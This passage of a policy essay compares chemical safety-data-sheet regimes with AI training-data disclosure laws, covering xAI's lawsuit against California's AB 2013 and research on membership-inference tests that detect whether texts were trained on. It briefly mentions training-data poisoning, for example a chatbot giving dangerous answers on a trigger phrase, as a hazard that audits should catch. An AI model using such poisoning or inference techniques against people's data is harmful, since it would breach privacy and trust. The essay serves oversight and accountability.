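Workers gained this access through a lawsuit. The 1983 rule had given only health professionals access to secrets, and the United Steelworkers union and the campaign group Public Citizen challenged it. In *United Steelworkers v. Auchter* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but told OSHA to let workers and their unions apply for access too.

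The court also narrowed what counts as a secret. OSHA had borrowed its definition from a standard 1939 legal reference work, then added a phrase that let a chemical's name qualify. The judges thought the addition went further than state law by protecting names that a competitor could discover by analysing the product. They ordered OSHA to exclude any identity that is "readily discoverable through reverse engineering", and the agency deleted the phrase that November. A supplier therefore can't hide an ingredient from workers if its rivals can easily identify it in a laboratory.

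### When disclosure takes property

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so a company can argue that a disclosure law takes its property. Two cases, one about pesticides and one about cigarettes, show what this claim depends on.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental studies that the Environmental Protection Agency required before the company could sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this research and rely on it when judging competitors' products, and Monsanto sued.

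The Court considered the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study. From October 1972 to September 1978, companies could mark data as a trade secret and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so the agency would be taking property if it published those studies or used them for a competitor. Earlier studies had no such guarantee. After September 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell. The Court did not block the law even for the protected studies, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

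Tobacco companies won *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a challenge to a Massachusetts law that required them to report the additives in each brand of cigarette in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so could reduce health risks. The companies already gave the federal government a list of ingredients, but the list did not show which brands contained which ingredients, and the government kept it confidential.

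A federal appeals court ruled for the companies, though the judges in the majority did not all share the same reasoning. The lead opinion found that the companies had good reason to expect secrecy and that the lists would make their recipes much easier to copy. It would have required the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets. It also distinguished Monsanto's bargain with the pesticide regulator from the situation of the cigarette makers, who would get nothing in return except permission to keep selling a lawful product.

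The Massachusetts law covered every additive, harmful or not. The same objection applies much less to OSHA's rule, because section 3 covers only hazardous ingredients and a supplier can withhold even their names.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, now SpacexAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published a short filing the next day that, by its own account, reveals no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

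xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources of training data are valuable because competitors don't know them. Its example is legal text. Many developers would think of collecting it from court websites, but some may use less obvious sources, such as the legal information site Justia. A competitor that learned of such a source could quickly acquire it too. xAI says the same of the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It began work in the spring of 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential.

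xAI also argues in its motion that the law does little for consumers. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to warn anybody of dangers, and xAI doubts that an ordinary user could judge a model by the sources or size of its datasets. It argues that tests of the finished model would be more useful. They are for judging many qualities, but they can miss text planted in the training data, and a photographer can't reliably use them to find out whether a developer used her pictures.

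xAI argues that California is violating its free speech rights by forcing it to convey a message it would rather not. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Finally, xAI claims that AB 2013 is too vague to follow, saying it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages.

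Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he allowed xAI to bring the case, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company, but found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

On property, the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. It had not alleged that its sources were unique, its datasets unusual in size or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can hardly describe a secret in a public complaint, but courts routinely let companies file such details under seal.

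The speech claim came closer to succeeding. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. The judge classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Factual and uncontroversial disclosures can face a test that is even easier for the state to meet, but he doubted that it applied in a case so different from the misleading advertising it was developed for.

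Judge Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free speech claim, perhaps by showing that high-level summaries have little use. Existing filings could help xAI make that case. OpenAI's California summary names no datasets, so the consumer in the judge's example could not find the answer there.

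He found the vagueness claim less convincing because the law follows "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. xAI's own usage is a good answer to the objection about "dataset", but a weaker one for "data point", which is a vaguer term.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and Judge Bernal paused the rest of his case to await the result. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*,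 explains. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect.

Several outside groups support California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit organisation, filed a brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups that compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. The organisation points out that the law doesn't require developers to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. It also describes people who might use the summaries, such as parents who want to know whether a chatbot was trained on a dataset known to contain child abuse images.

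The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also sides with California. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 doesn't appear to unduly burden xAI's speech.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, suggests that removing certain data is probably the best protection against the use of AI to make weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless it discloses its data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments support the first claim. But AB 2013 requires a developer to say only whether and why it cleaned its data, so a developer could comply without mentioning dangerous biology.

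*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted general summaries. California's best defence is to accept these summaries as sufficient, because xAI would then struggle to show that complying would reveal any of its secrets. But accepting them would also make it hard for the state to demand the names of datasets or websites later. At the oral argument on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

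The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and none had appeared by early December. Its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Developers must keep posting their summaries in the meantime.

In a recent precedent from the judges' own court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected drug makers' speech and property claims against an Oregon law that requires them to report their prices and costs to the state. Oregon publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, notes that the state has not released any.

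PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling. Scherer (2026) reports in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that the Court asked for the federal government's views in June. xAI argues that AB 2013 is harsher than laws under which the need for disclosure is weighed case by case, as it is in Oregon before a secret is released.

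xAI's property claim could also depend on when it released each model. Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out afterwards, when xAI knew about the law. If a court followed the reasoning in *Monsanto*, the claim would be stronger for the first two, although the later models may well have used some of the same data. Sokhansanj also thinks the law's coverage of models released since 2022 could help xAI.

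### A similar compromise for data

OSHA requires suppliers to disclose specific facts but lets them withhold particular ones for a stated reason. California's AB 2013 has no exception for secrets and instead protects them by requiring very little disclosure. A law modeled on OSHA's rule could require much more, because a developer with a real secret could withhold that one fact without making the whole document vague.

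California already does something similar in SB 53, its law on the safety of the most advanced models. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but as far as possible they must say what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the complete version for five years.

A version for training data might look like this:

| Who sees it | What the developer provides | Conditions |
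|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Hazards and precautions; types of source, with the share of each in a fixed range; names of public datasets and of models that wrote synthetic text; a note wherever something is missing | None |
| Regulators | The full list of sources, exact shares, file hashes, licences and filtering rules, with reasons for each claim of secrecy | The regulator keeps it confidential |
| Independent auditors | The same records, and the data itself where they need it | A confidentiality agreement, with published conclusions |
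| Rights holders and people described in the data | Whether the developer used a particular work, website or personal record | Proof of ownership or identity |
| Investigators in an emergency | The names of suspect sources | Immediate access, with paperwork afterwards |

The public ranges could be the ones OSHA uses. English Wikipedia supplied about 3% of GPT-3's training text, which would appear as 1–5%. Readers would learn much more from such ranges than from a list of source types, and the exact mixture would stay secret.

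A hospital might find that its chatbot gives dangerous answers whenever a certain phrase appears. In such an emergency, investigators would need to know quickly which sources an attacker could have altered. The developer should answer first and settle the confidentiality terms afterwards, as in the poisoned worker's case.

Courts have already tried a form of confidential access. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, the plaintiffs' side could sign a confidentiality agreement and then inspect training data on a secure computer with no internet connection. xAI cites an order from that case as evidence that training data is a trade secret. The order also suggests a developer can show its data to an opponent without publishing it.

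Rights holders would still depend on the developer's records and honesty. In another copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A regulator with the full list could check an answer like Meta's, but an individual author could not.

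A public hazard section would reduce the conflict over property but might worsen the conflict over speech. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because the science was too disputed for the warning to count as purely factual. In November 2026 it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A required statement such as "Contains names and phone numbers" would probably survive a legal challenge, since a developer can check it. "May treat women unfairly" would be easier to challenge unless the developer's own tests supported it.

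### If the source list is the secret

The chemical compromise works because a supplier can usually describe a hazard without naming the ingredient. "Causes severe skin burns" applies to hundreds of substances. Some descriptions of data are similarly general, such as "contains detailed data on human viruses". But when the hazard is the data's source, describing it reveals much of the secret. "Contains novels copied from a pirate site" leaves competitors with few sites to consider and gives the novelists grounds for a lawsuit.

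Withholding the names of data sources also makes it harder to discover hazards that the developer doesn't know about. Researchers found the illegal images in LAION-5B because they could examine the dataset. A developer that had described its training data only as "captioned images from the web" would have hidden its model's connection to those images. The unions made much the same argument about chemicals in the 1980s. A regulator with a searchable list of sources could at least find out which models a new discovery affects.

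The test from *Auchter* helps separate stronger claims of secrecy from weaker ones. Common Crawl's files are public, and website owners can often see a developer's crawler in their site's records. xAI concedes that many developers' datasets overlap. A developer therefore has a poor case for hiding the name of a large public dataset or the fact that it scraped a famous website. It has a better case for hiding data it commissioned or bought privately, as well as its filtering rules and the exact weight it gives each source, which resemble the secret processes that OSHA never makes a supplier reveal.

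xAI has an answer to this, which is that a combination of public sources can be a trade secret even if every item on the list is well known. Courts have accepted that principle in other industries. It is a serious objection to publishing hundreds of thousands of domain names ranked by size, as the European template requires of some large companies. It has much less force against telling one website owner whether a developer used her site. She could prove that she controls the site by placing a file on it, as search engines already ask owners to do, and a competitor could not use the same method to reconstruct the whole list unless it controlled a great many sites.

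A confidentiality agreement would be impractical for these answers, because a large corpus may have millions of rights holders. Some would publish what they learned, and a competitor could gradually collect the results. The developer would lose part of its secret, but much more slowly than if it had to post the whole list.

xAI describes the hardest case, a public website that anyone could copy but few competitors have thought of using. Naming the site would destroy its value as a secret, and competitors could not easily discover it from the finished model. The chemical rule would let a supplier keep such a name off the sheet. A data rule should probably allow the same, provided that the developer describes the site's hazards, shows the name to the regulator and answers the site's owner if she asks.

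## Who checks chemical and product documents, and how accurate they are

If a developer may withhold its training data sources as long as it describes their hazards, readers have to trust the description. Buyers of chemicals must do the same, because nobody approves a safety data sheet before the supplier sends it out. Regulators and courts check such documents in four main ways, which differ in who pays and who is held responsible for errors.

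| Method | Who checks, and when | Who pays | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own declaration (safety data sheets) | Government inspectors, who look at some sheets after the sale | The supplier for the sheet, taxpayers for the inspections | The supplier, through a fine or an order to correct the sheet |
| Dossier filed with an agency (EU chemical registration) | Agency staff, who examine a share of the files | The company, for the data and a registration fee | The company, which must supply missing data or face national enforcement |
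| Laboratory test and certificate (US children's products) | An approved laboratory, before the sale | The maker or importer | The company that issues the certificate; the laboratory may lose its approval |
| Failure-to-warn lawsuit | A court, after an injury | Usually each side, for its own lawyers and experts | The supplier, through damages |

### Sheets that suppliers write themselves

OSHA requires no qualifications of the people who write data sheets. Large manufacturers employ specialists, while smaller ones hire consultants or do the work themselves. OSHA considers this a significant reason the sheets vary in quality.

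The agency does enforce the Hazard Communication Standard. In fiscal year 2003 it issued more than 7,000 citations under the standard, the second-highest number for any of its standards. The penalties came to about $1.3 million, or less than $200 per citation. Few citations were for inaccurate sheets. An inspector can see at once that an employer has no sheets, but needs to know some toxicology to notice that a sheet leaves out a cancer risk.

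In 2004 OSHA announced a way round this problem. It would choose certain chemicals, list the words and phrases that an accurate sheet for each one should contain, and have inspectors check sheets at workplaces for them. A manufacturer whose sheet fell short would get a letter and risk a citation only if it failed to reply or to correct the sheet.

### Dossiers filed with an agency

The European Union also requires data sheets, but it has a second layer of checking. Under REACH, its main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and file a dossier on its properties and hazards. ECHA must examine a minimum share of these dossiers, which rose from 5% to 20% in 2019, according to JD Supra. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026) reports that the agency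 had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5% of the total, by the end of 2025.

ECHA made 313 dossier checks in 2024 and sent companies 208 decisions asking for more data, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). It also followed up earlier requests about 241 substances. Companies had supplied the data in about 70% of these cases, and ECHA passed the rest to national authorities to enforce. These figures do not show how many dossiers are deficient overall, because ECHA concentrates on those that seem likely to have gaps.

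A dossier system can also miss companies that never file. EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) reports that inspectors in one project found no REACH registration for one in three substances in the imported mixtures they checked.

ECHA's *Report on Improvement of Quality of SDS* (2019) notes that faults in the safety assessments companies prepare for registration usually reappear in the data sheets customers receive. Checking the dossier therefore has a clear advantage, because correcting one assessment could improve many sheets.

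### Laboratory tests and certificates

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must approve any laboratory that tests children's products for certification. For other regulated goods, the maker may rely on its own tests or on a "reasonable testing program", as CPSC's *Certificates of Compliance* (2025) explains.

GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examines how well this system works. In September 2025 the commission had 702 approved laboratories, of which 606 were independent, 59 belonged wholly or partly to governments, and 37 belonged to manufacturers. The commission lacks the staff and money to accredit laboratories itself, so it relies on accrediting bodies that belong to an international association and reassess each laboratory at least every five years.

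The company that needs the certificate usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. The commission guards against this most carefully when a manufacturer owns the laboratory, by checking whether products the laboratory passed later broke the rules. It does not do this for independent laboratories, though in 2022 it withdrew approval from two of them. One had issued false test reports, and the other had put a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports.

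According to CPSC's published list, the commission has since withdrawn approval from another laboratory, Shenzhen LCS, after finding evidence that a manufacturer had unduly influenced its tests. In January 2026 the commission withdrew approval from four more Chinese laboratories, for reasons that included falsified reports and concealed loss of accreditation. CPSC (2026) told companies that had relied on these laboratories to have their products tested again. According to GAO, information from outsiders prompted 19 of the commission's 21 laboratory investigations between 2014 and August 2025.

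Until July 2026, the commission normally saw a certificate only after its staff had picked a shipment to examine, so certificates could not help staff choose shipments. Importers must now file each certificate's main details electronically before the goods enter the US market, and software uses those details to estimate each shipment's risk. CPSC (2026) stresses that the change creates no new testing duties and does not apply to domestic manufacturers.

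Inspectors can examine only a small share of imports, so they need help choosing which shipments to check. About 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country in fiscal year 2024. The commission completed about 66,000 examinations that year across all types of consumer products, fewer than one for every 2,000 shipments of children's products alone. In August 2025, it had staff at only 23 of 328 ports. Electronic filing should help inspectors choose better, but in January 2026 GAO found that the commission had no plan for checking whether importers file accurate data. The commission agreed to make one.

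A certificate's value also depends on the limit the product has to meet. Congress told the commission to review its lead limits at least every five years, but GAO found that it had never reviewed them since they took effect, in 2009 for paint and 2011 for the product itself.

### Lawsuits after an injury

Workers' compensation laws generally stop injured American workers from suing their employers, so they sue the chemical's supplier for failing to warn them. They usually have to show that the supplier knew or should have known of the danger, that its warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. The court can make the supplier hand over internal records, which an inspector checking a data sheet would rarely see.

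Asbestos is the best-known example. Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, handled asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and then sued its manufacturers. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against them for failing to warn him, but Borel had died before the trial. The case led to a huge number of similar claims. This kind of check can come late, though. The court ruled 37 years after Borel's first exposure. A worker who has handled dozens of products may also never be able to prove which one caused a cancer.

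### How accurate the sheets are

In 1991 OSHA commissioned one of the most detailed American studies. An occupational physician and a toxicologist compared 150 data sheets with readily available reference works and judged four kinds of information:

| Information | Share of sheets judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Health effects | 37% |
| First aid | 76% |
| Protective equipment | 47% |
| Exposure limits | 47% |
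| All four | 11% |

The 11% figure makes the sheets look worse than they were, because it excludes any sheet with even one partly accurate answer. The reviewers classed only 10% of the sheets as inaccurate overall, and newer sheets did better. But the test was lenient in one respect. The reviewers judged the four kinds of information against the ingredients each sheet named, so a sheet could score well even if the supplier had left an ingredient out.

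Lead and certain glycol ethers, a group of solvents, are well-known reproductive hazards, but other researchers found that 421 of 678 sheets for them (62%) did not mention the reproductive system. In a 1999 study of 56 sheets, nearly all had at least minor errors in their first-aid advice. The sheets often suggested inducing vomiting in patients who had swallowed a chemical, even though this can make the injury worse. Poison control centres told the researchers that they generally used the sheets only for their ingredient lists, which they often found incomplete.

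A mistake on a data sheet can be dangerous. One university researcher spilled a small amount of dimethylmercury on a latex glove, the kind the data sheet recommended, and died ten months later. Tests then showed that the chemical passes through latex almost instantly. At a steel plant in Indiana, two workers died when a liquid caught fire, and the company's sheet had not mentioned that the liquid could burn. Even so, OSHA points out that none of the accident reports the Chemical Safety Board had completed by the end of 2003 named an inaccurate sheet as a cause.

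European inspectors have examined many more safety data sheets. In 2011 and 2012 they checked 4,500 and found defects in about half, according to ECHA. In 2023 they checked more than 2,500 in 28 countries, and 35% broke the rules. Suppliers had provided a sheet in 96% of the cases that required one, according to Textination's *ECHA* (2024), which reproduces the agency's announcement. But 27% of the sheets had deficient information, such as an incorrect hazard or ingredient. The inspectors mostly responded with written advice.

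ECHA thinks compliance has improved, and it probably has, but the two percentages do not measure the change, because the 2023 inspectors paid special attention to newly compulsory information, such as whether a chemical disrupts hormones. That information was missing from 48% of the sheets that needed it.

Some defects matter more than others. ECHA's 2019 report covers 197 safety data sheets from 12 countries. Inspectors found that the classification was missing or inadequate in 34% of the sheets they checked for it, a defect that could hide the main danger from a user. They found a problem with the emergency telephone number in 43%. ECHA warns that this sample may not represent the market.

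In *Obstructing the Right to Know*, Brody, Avila and colleagues used software to screen 655 sheets. They work for the BlueGreen Alliance, an advocacy group of labour unions and environmental organisations, and for Clearya, which developed the software. They chose 34 chemicals whose long-term hazards at least three official bodies agreed on, so a supplier could hardly blame an inaccurate warning on scientific doubt. They found inaccurate warnings on 30% of the sheets. Of the sheets for substances that cause cancer, 15% left this out of the hazard section, including one for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen.

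Both organisations want tougher enforcement, and they selected notorious chemicals, so the 30% is not an estimate for sheets in general. Warnings of harm to reproduction were missing from 22% of the relevant American sheets and 27% of those from Asia and the Pacific, but only 10% of the European ones. The European figure may be lower because EU law fixes the classification of many well-studied chemicals, so suppliers can copy the official classification instead of working it out.

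Suppliers seem to do worse with newer materials. *NanoSafe III* cites a study of 67 sheets for nanomaterials, whose particles are so small that they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The researchers rated 36% of the sheets unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Suppliers often reuse the bulk material's sheet unchanged.

Checkers have to test a product to find ingredients that the supplier never listed, because comparing the sheet with reference works cannot reveal them. *The Verification of Hazardous Ingredients Disclosures in Selected Material Safety Data Sheets* presents three cases in which Canadian auditors did such testing, on a mining lubricant, a detergent for cleaning aircraft and an epoxy thinner. Chemical analysis found undeclared hazardous ingredients in all three, at concentrations that the suppliers should have disclosed. The article covers these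 products because their sheets were incomplete, so it does not show how common the problem is. But *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008), a review of 24 studies, reports that most of those studies found sheets with chemicals missing, including known carcinogens.

OSHA objected to much of this research in its 2004 review. It called the evidence anecdotal because the studies covered few sheets and some were quite old. It also thought some researchers had judged sheets by their own criteria. Researchers in one study marked down sheets for toluene diisocyanate, an industrial chemical that causes asthma, if they warned of "respiratory sensitization" without using the word "asthma", although OSHA accepts either term.

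These are fair objections to the percentages, and nobody knows what share of all sheets is wrong. OSHA acknowledged that nobody had done a comprehensive study, which would be slow and expensive. But it accepted that inaccurate sheets were in circulation, and officials in other countries had told it of similar problems. The research is good enough to show that suppliers sometimes leave out serious, well-documented hazards, and that neither the legal duty nor the threat of a lawsuit reliably prevents this.

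### Food labels and random samples

The accuracy of American food labels has been measured better, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a random sample. In 1994 and again in 1996, it had laboratories analyse 300 products and compare the results with the nutrition panels. The rules allow, for example, up to 20% more fat than the label states and up to 20% less of a natural vitamin.

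In 1994, 87% of the label figures overall were within the permitted range, rising to 91% in 1996. The figures for vitamins A and C were less accurate. According to GAO (2008), the vitamin A figure was outside the range for 48% of samples in the first survey and 47% in the second. For vitamin C, the share fell from 48% to 12%. FDA (1996) emphasised the 91% and suggested that difficulties in measuring vitamin A might explain part of its poor result, so a laboratory test can leave doubt about whether the label or the measurement is wrong.

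The FDA had not repeated the random survey by 2008, when it told GAO that it had limited resources and other priorities. From 2000 to 2006 it tested 1,651 products, and 24% broke the rules. But inspectors had often chosen the products because something was obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar, so the results could not show whether labels in general were getting better or worse. The FDA could not give GAO any figures for 2007 because the person who analysed them had retired.

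Officials can also make a check sound more thorough than it was. FoodIngredientsFirst's *FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* (2006) reports a complaint by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a lobby group. The FDA had implied to Congress that inspectors checked more than 28,000 labels for inaccurate nutrition information. According to the group, the inspectors had only checked that each label had a nutrition panel.

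*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this history as a warning for AI and argues that the government has in effect left food companies to police their own labels. *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) summarises a similar argument by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, who adds that the Department of Agriculture appears to have given up random sampling too.

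Lawsuits have not made up for the gaps in checking. Shen and colleagues note that consumers have no federal right to sue over a misleading food label, although competitors do. POM Wonderful, a competing juice company, sued Coca-Cola over the label of a drink that contained very little pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

### Which method suits training data

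The European and Californian laws on training data both rely on the developer's own declaration. The EU's AI Office can demand the records behind a summary, but California's AB 2013 names no agency to inspect summaries. If developers behave like chemical suppliers, most will eventually publish documentation in roughly the right format, and a sizeable share of it will be wrong or incomplete.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to correct this. Shen and colleagues explain that anyone who sues over a breach of AB 2013 would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, not just from the training. Private plaintiffs also could not collect civil penalties, so a novelist would do better to sue for copyright infringement. The state could collect penalties, but only up to $2,500 per violation.

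Certificates need a limit to test against, such as the maximum of 100 parts per million for lead in a toy, and no law sets one for leaked medical records or planted text in training data. An outside auditor could still confirm narrower statements, such as the size of the corpus or the names of its largest sources. The regulator should choose the auditor and bill the developer, to avoid the problems the CPSC has had with laboratories.

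The REACH dossier is the best model, mainly because there are few AI developers. ECHA has received more than 60,000 dossiers, whereas the AI Accountability Lab's counts of published and missing summaries add up to 126. The AI Office could realistically read every filing and pursue every company that had not filed, although a corpus would take much longer to examine than a chemical dossier.

It could also publish an official list of datasets with known hazards, such as the original LAION-5B. If fixed classifications do explain why European data sheets are more accurate, the list should help AI developers too. They would not each have to assess the same dataset, and the AI Office could easily see when a developer had left out a warning.

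Reading the filings would not reveal a source that the developer had left out of both its summary and its dossier. Just as the Canadian auditors had to analyse the products, the AI Office or its auditors would sometimes have to compare the corpus itself with the list. They should choose some of these cases at random, as the FDA once did. Examining only suspicious filings would probably catch more offenders, but it would show very little about whether the others were accurate.

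## How a statement about training data could be checked

A chemist who doubts a safety data sheet can analyse a sample of the product and may find an unlisted ingredient. An AI model is much harder to analyse because training turns the corpus into billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to turn those numbers back into a list of sources. An inspector can query the finished model, read the corpus if the developer provides it, or examine the records of the training run.

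The inspector needs to find out whether the developer used the data it declared and whether it left anything out. Shen and colleagues call these precision and recall, the terms used for search results. Declared data is easier to check because the inspector knows what to look for. If a developer says it trained on Wikipedia, the inspector can test the model on Wikipedia articles, but those tests won't reveal an undeclared collection of pirated novels. The inspector would have to suspect that the novels were used and find copies to test. Developers also have more reason to hide a source than to invent one, so checking for omissions is usually more important as well as harder.

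### Five levels of access

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into two levels of description and three of access to the data itself.

| Level | What the checker gets | What the checker can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of size, sources, contents and cleaning | Whether the answers are complete and consistent | Whether they are true |
| 1b. Supply chain | An account of collection, licences, consent, vendors and workers | Whether the account matches any contracts supplied | Whether people really consented or received the stated pay |
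| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no for each item the checker asks about | Whether the developer reports having a particular work | Whether the answer is right, and anything nobody asks about |
| 2b. Samples | Part of the data, or the instructions for generating it | What the data looks like and, if the sample is random, its rough make-up | Rare items |
| 2c. Full dataset | Everything from one or more stages of training | Any count or search the checker wants | Whether the developer also trained on something else |

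The European and Californian summaries stop at the first two levels, and according to Shen and colleagues no current policy requires membership queries. An author who wants to know whether one book is in the training data needs at least the ability to make such a query. Someone who wants to know whether a medical corpus represents a hospital's patients needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

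The checker has to choose which documents to sample, because a developer could pick its cleanest ones. A random sample of 1,000 documents would show what share of the training data is synthetic to within about three percentage points. It would almost certainly miss 250 planted documents among billions.

### Testing a model for a particular text

An outsider with access only to the model can try membership inference. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its loss on a text measures how badly it predicted the tokens that came next. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that the text was in the training data.

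Some texts, such as a standard legal disclaimer, are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them. The tester therefore compares the model's loss on the text with that of a reference model that never trained on it. If the tested model's loss is lower by more than a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in its training data.

A low threshold catches more of the training texts but also wrongly flags more texts that the model wasn't trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average accuracy doesn't show this problem, and that researchers should report how many training texts a test catches when it wrongly flags very few others, such as one in a thousand. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard. The test they proposed, which compares the model with many reference models, was ten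 times as powerful when few texts were wrongly flagged.

The method takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, the biggest with about a billion parameters, to try it on a larger scale. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that a text from the corpus gets a higher score than one from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. With ordinary training, the AUC never reached 0.7, even with 128 reference models. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 for one small model when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

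Tests that need less computation do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training data is public, so the researchers knew which texts the models had been trained on. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by one of the simplest tests, which compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Collections of school maths problems were much easier to detect than web pages.

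Shi and colleagues matched the texts from inside and outside the corpus for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality, which many earlier studies had not done. Some of those studies compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, which a program can tell apart by their subjects without using the model. When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, AUCs rose or fell by as much as 0.42. A high score from a badly matched test is therefore poor evidence against a developer.

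### One document or a whole collection

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, using the same data in the same order as its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, except that they replaced some of the original documents with others. They chose these replacements from 7,814 matched pairs, tossing a coin to decide which document in each pair to insert. The institute's own model served as an almost perfect reference because it had trained on everything except the insertions.

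The test had an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had seen once. But with a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents the model had not seen, the test identified only 3.8% of those it had. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text raised that share to 31.4%.

If a publisher tested 10,000 articles and a developer had trained on 1,000 of them, a test with the lower detection rate would correctly flag 38 articles and wrongly flag 90, so most of the accusations would be false. At the higher rate, which requires a better reference model than any real publisher would have, the test would correctly flag 314, and about one accusation in five would still be false.

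Repetition makes detection much easier. For scientific papers, the test began to detect most of the inserted documents somewhere between four and eight copies. Combining evidence from many documents also helps. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues would have an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They would need 14 pairs if they had to retrain the reference model with the data in a different order, and 87 if they used the published model from before the final stage. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore much more likely to be able to detect training on its work than a blogger with one post.

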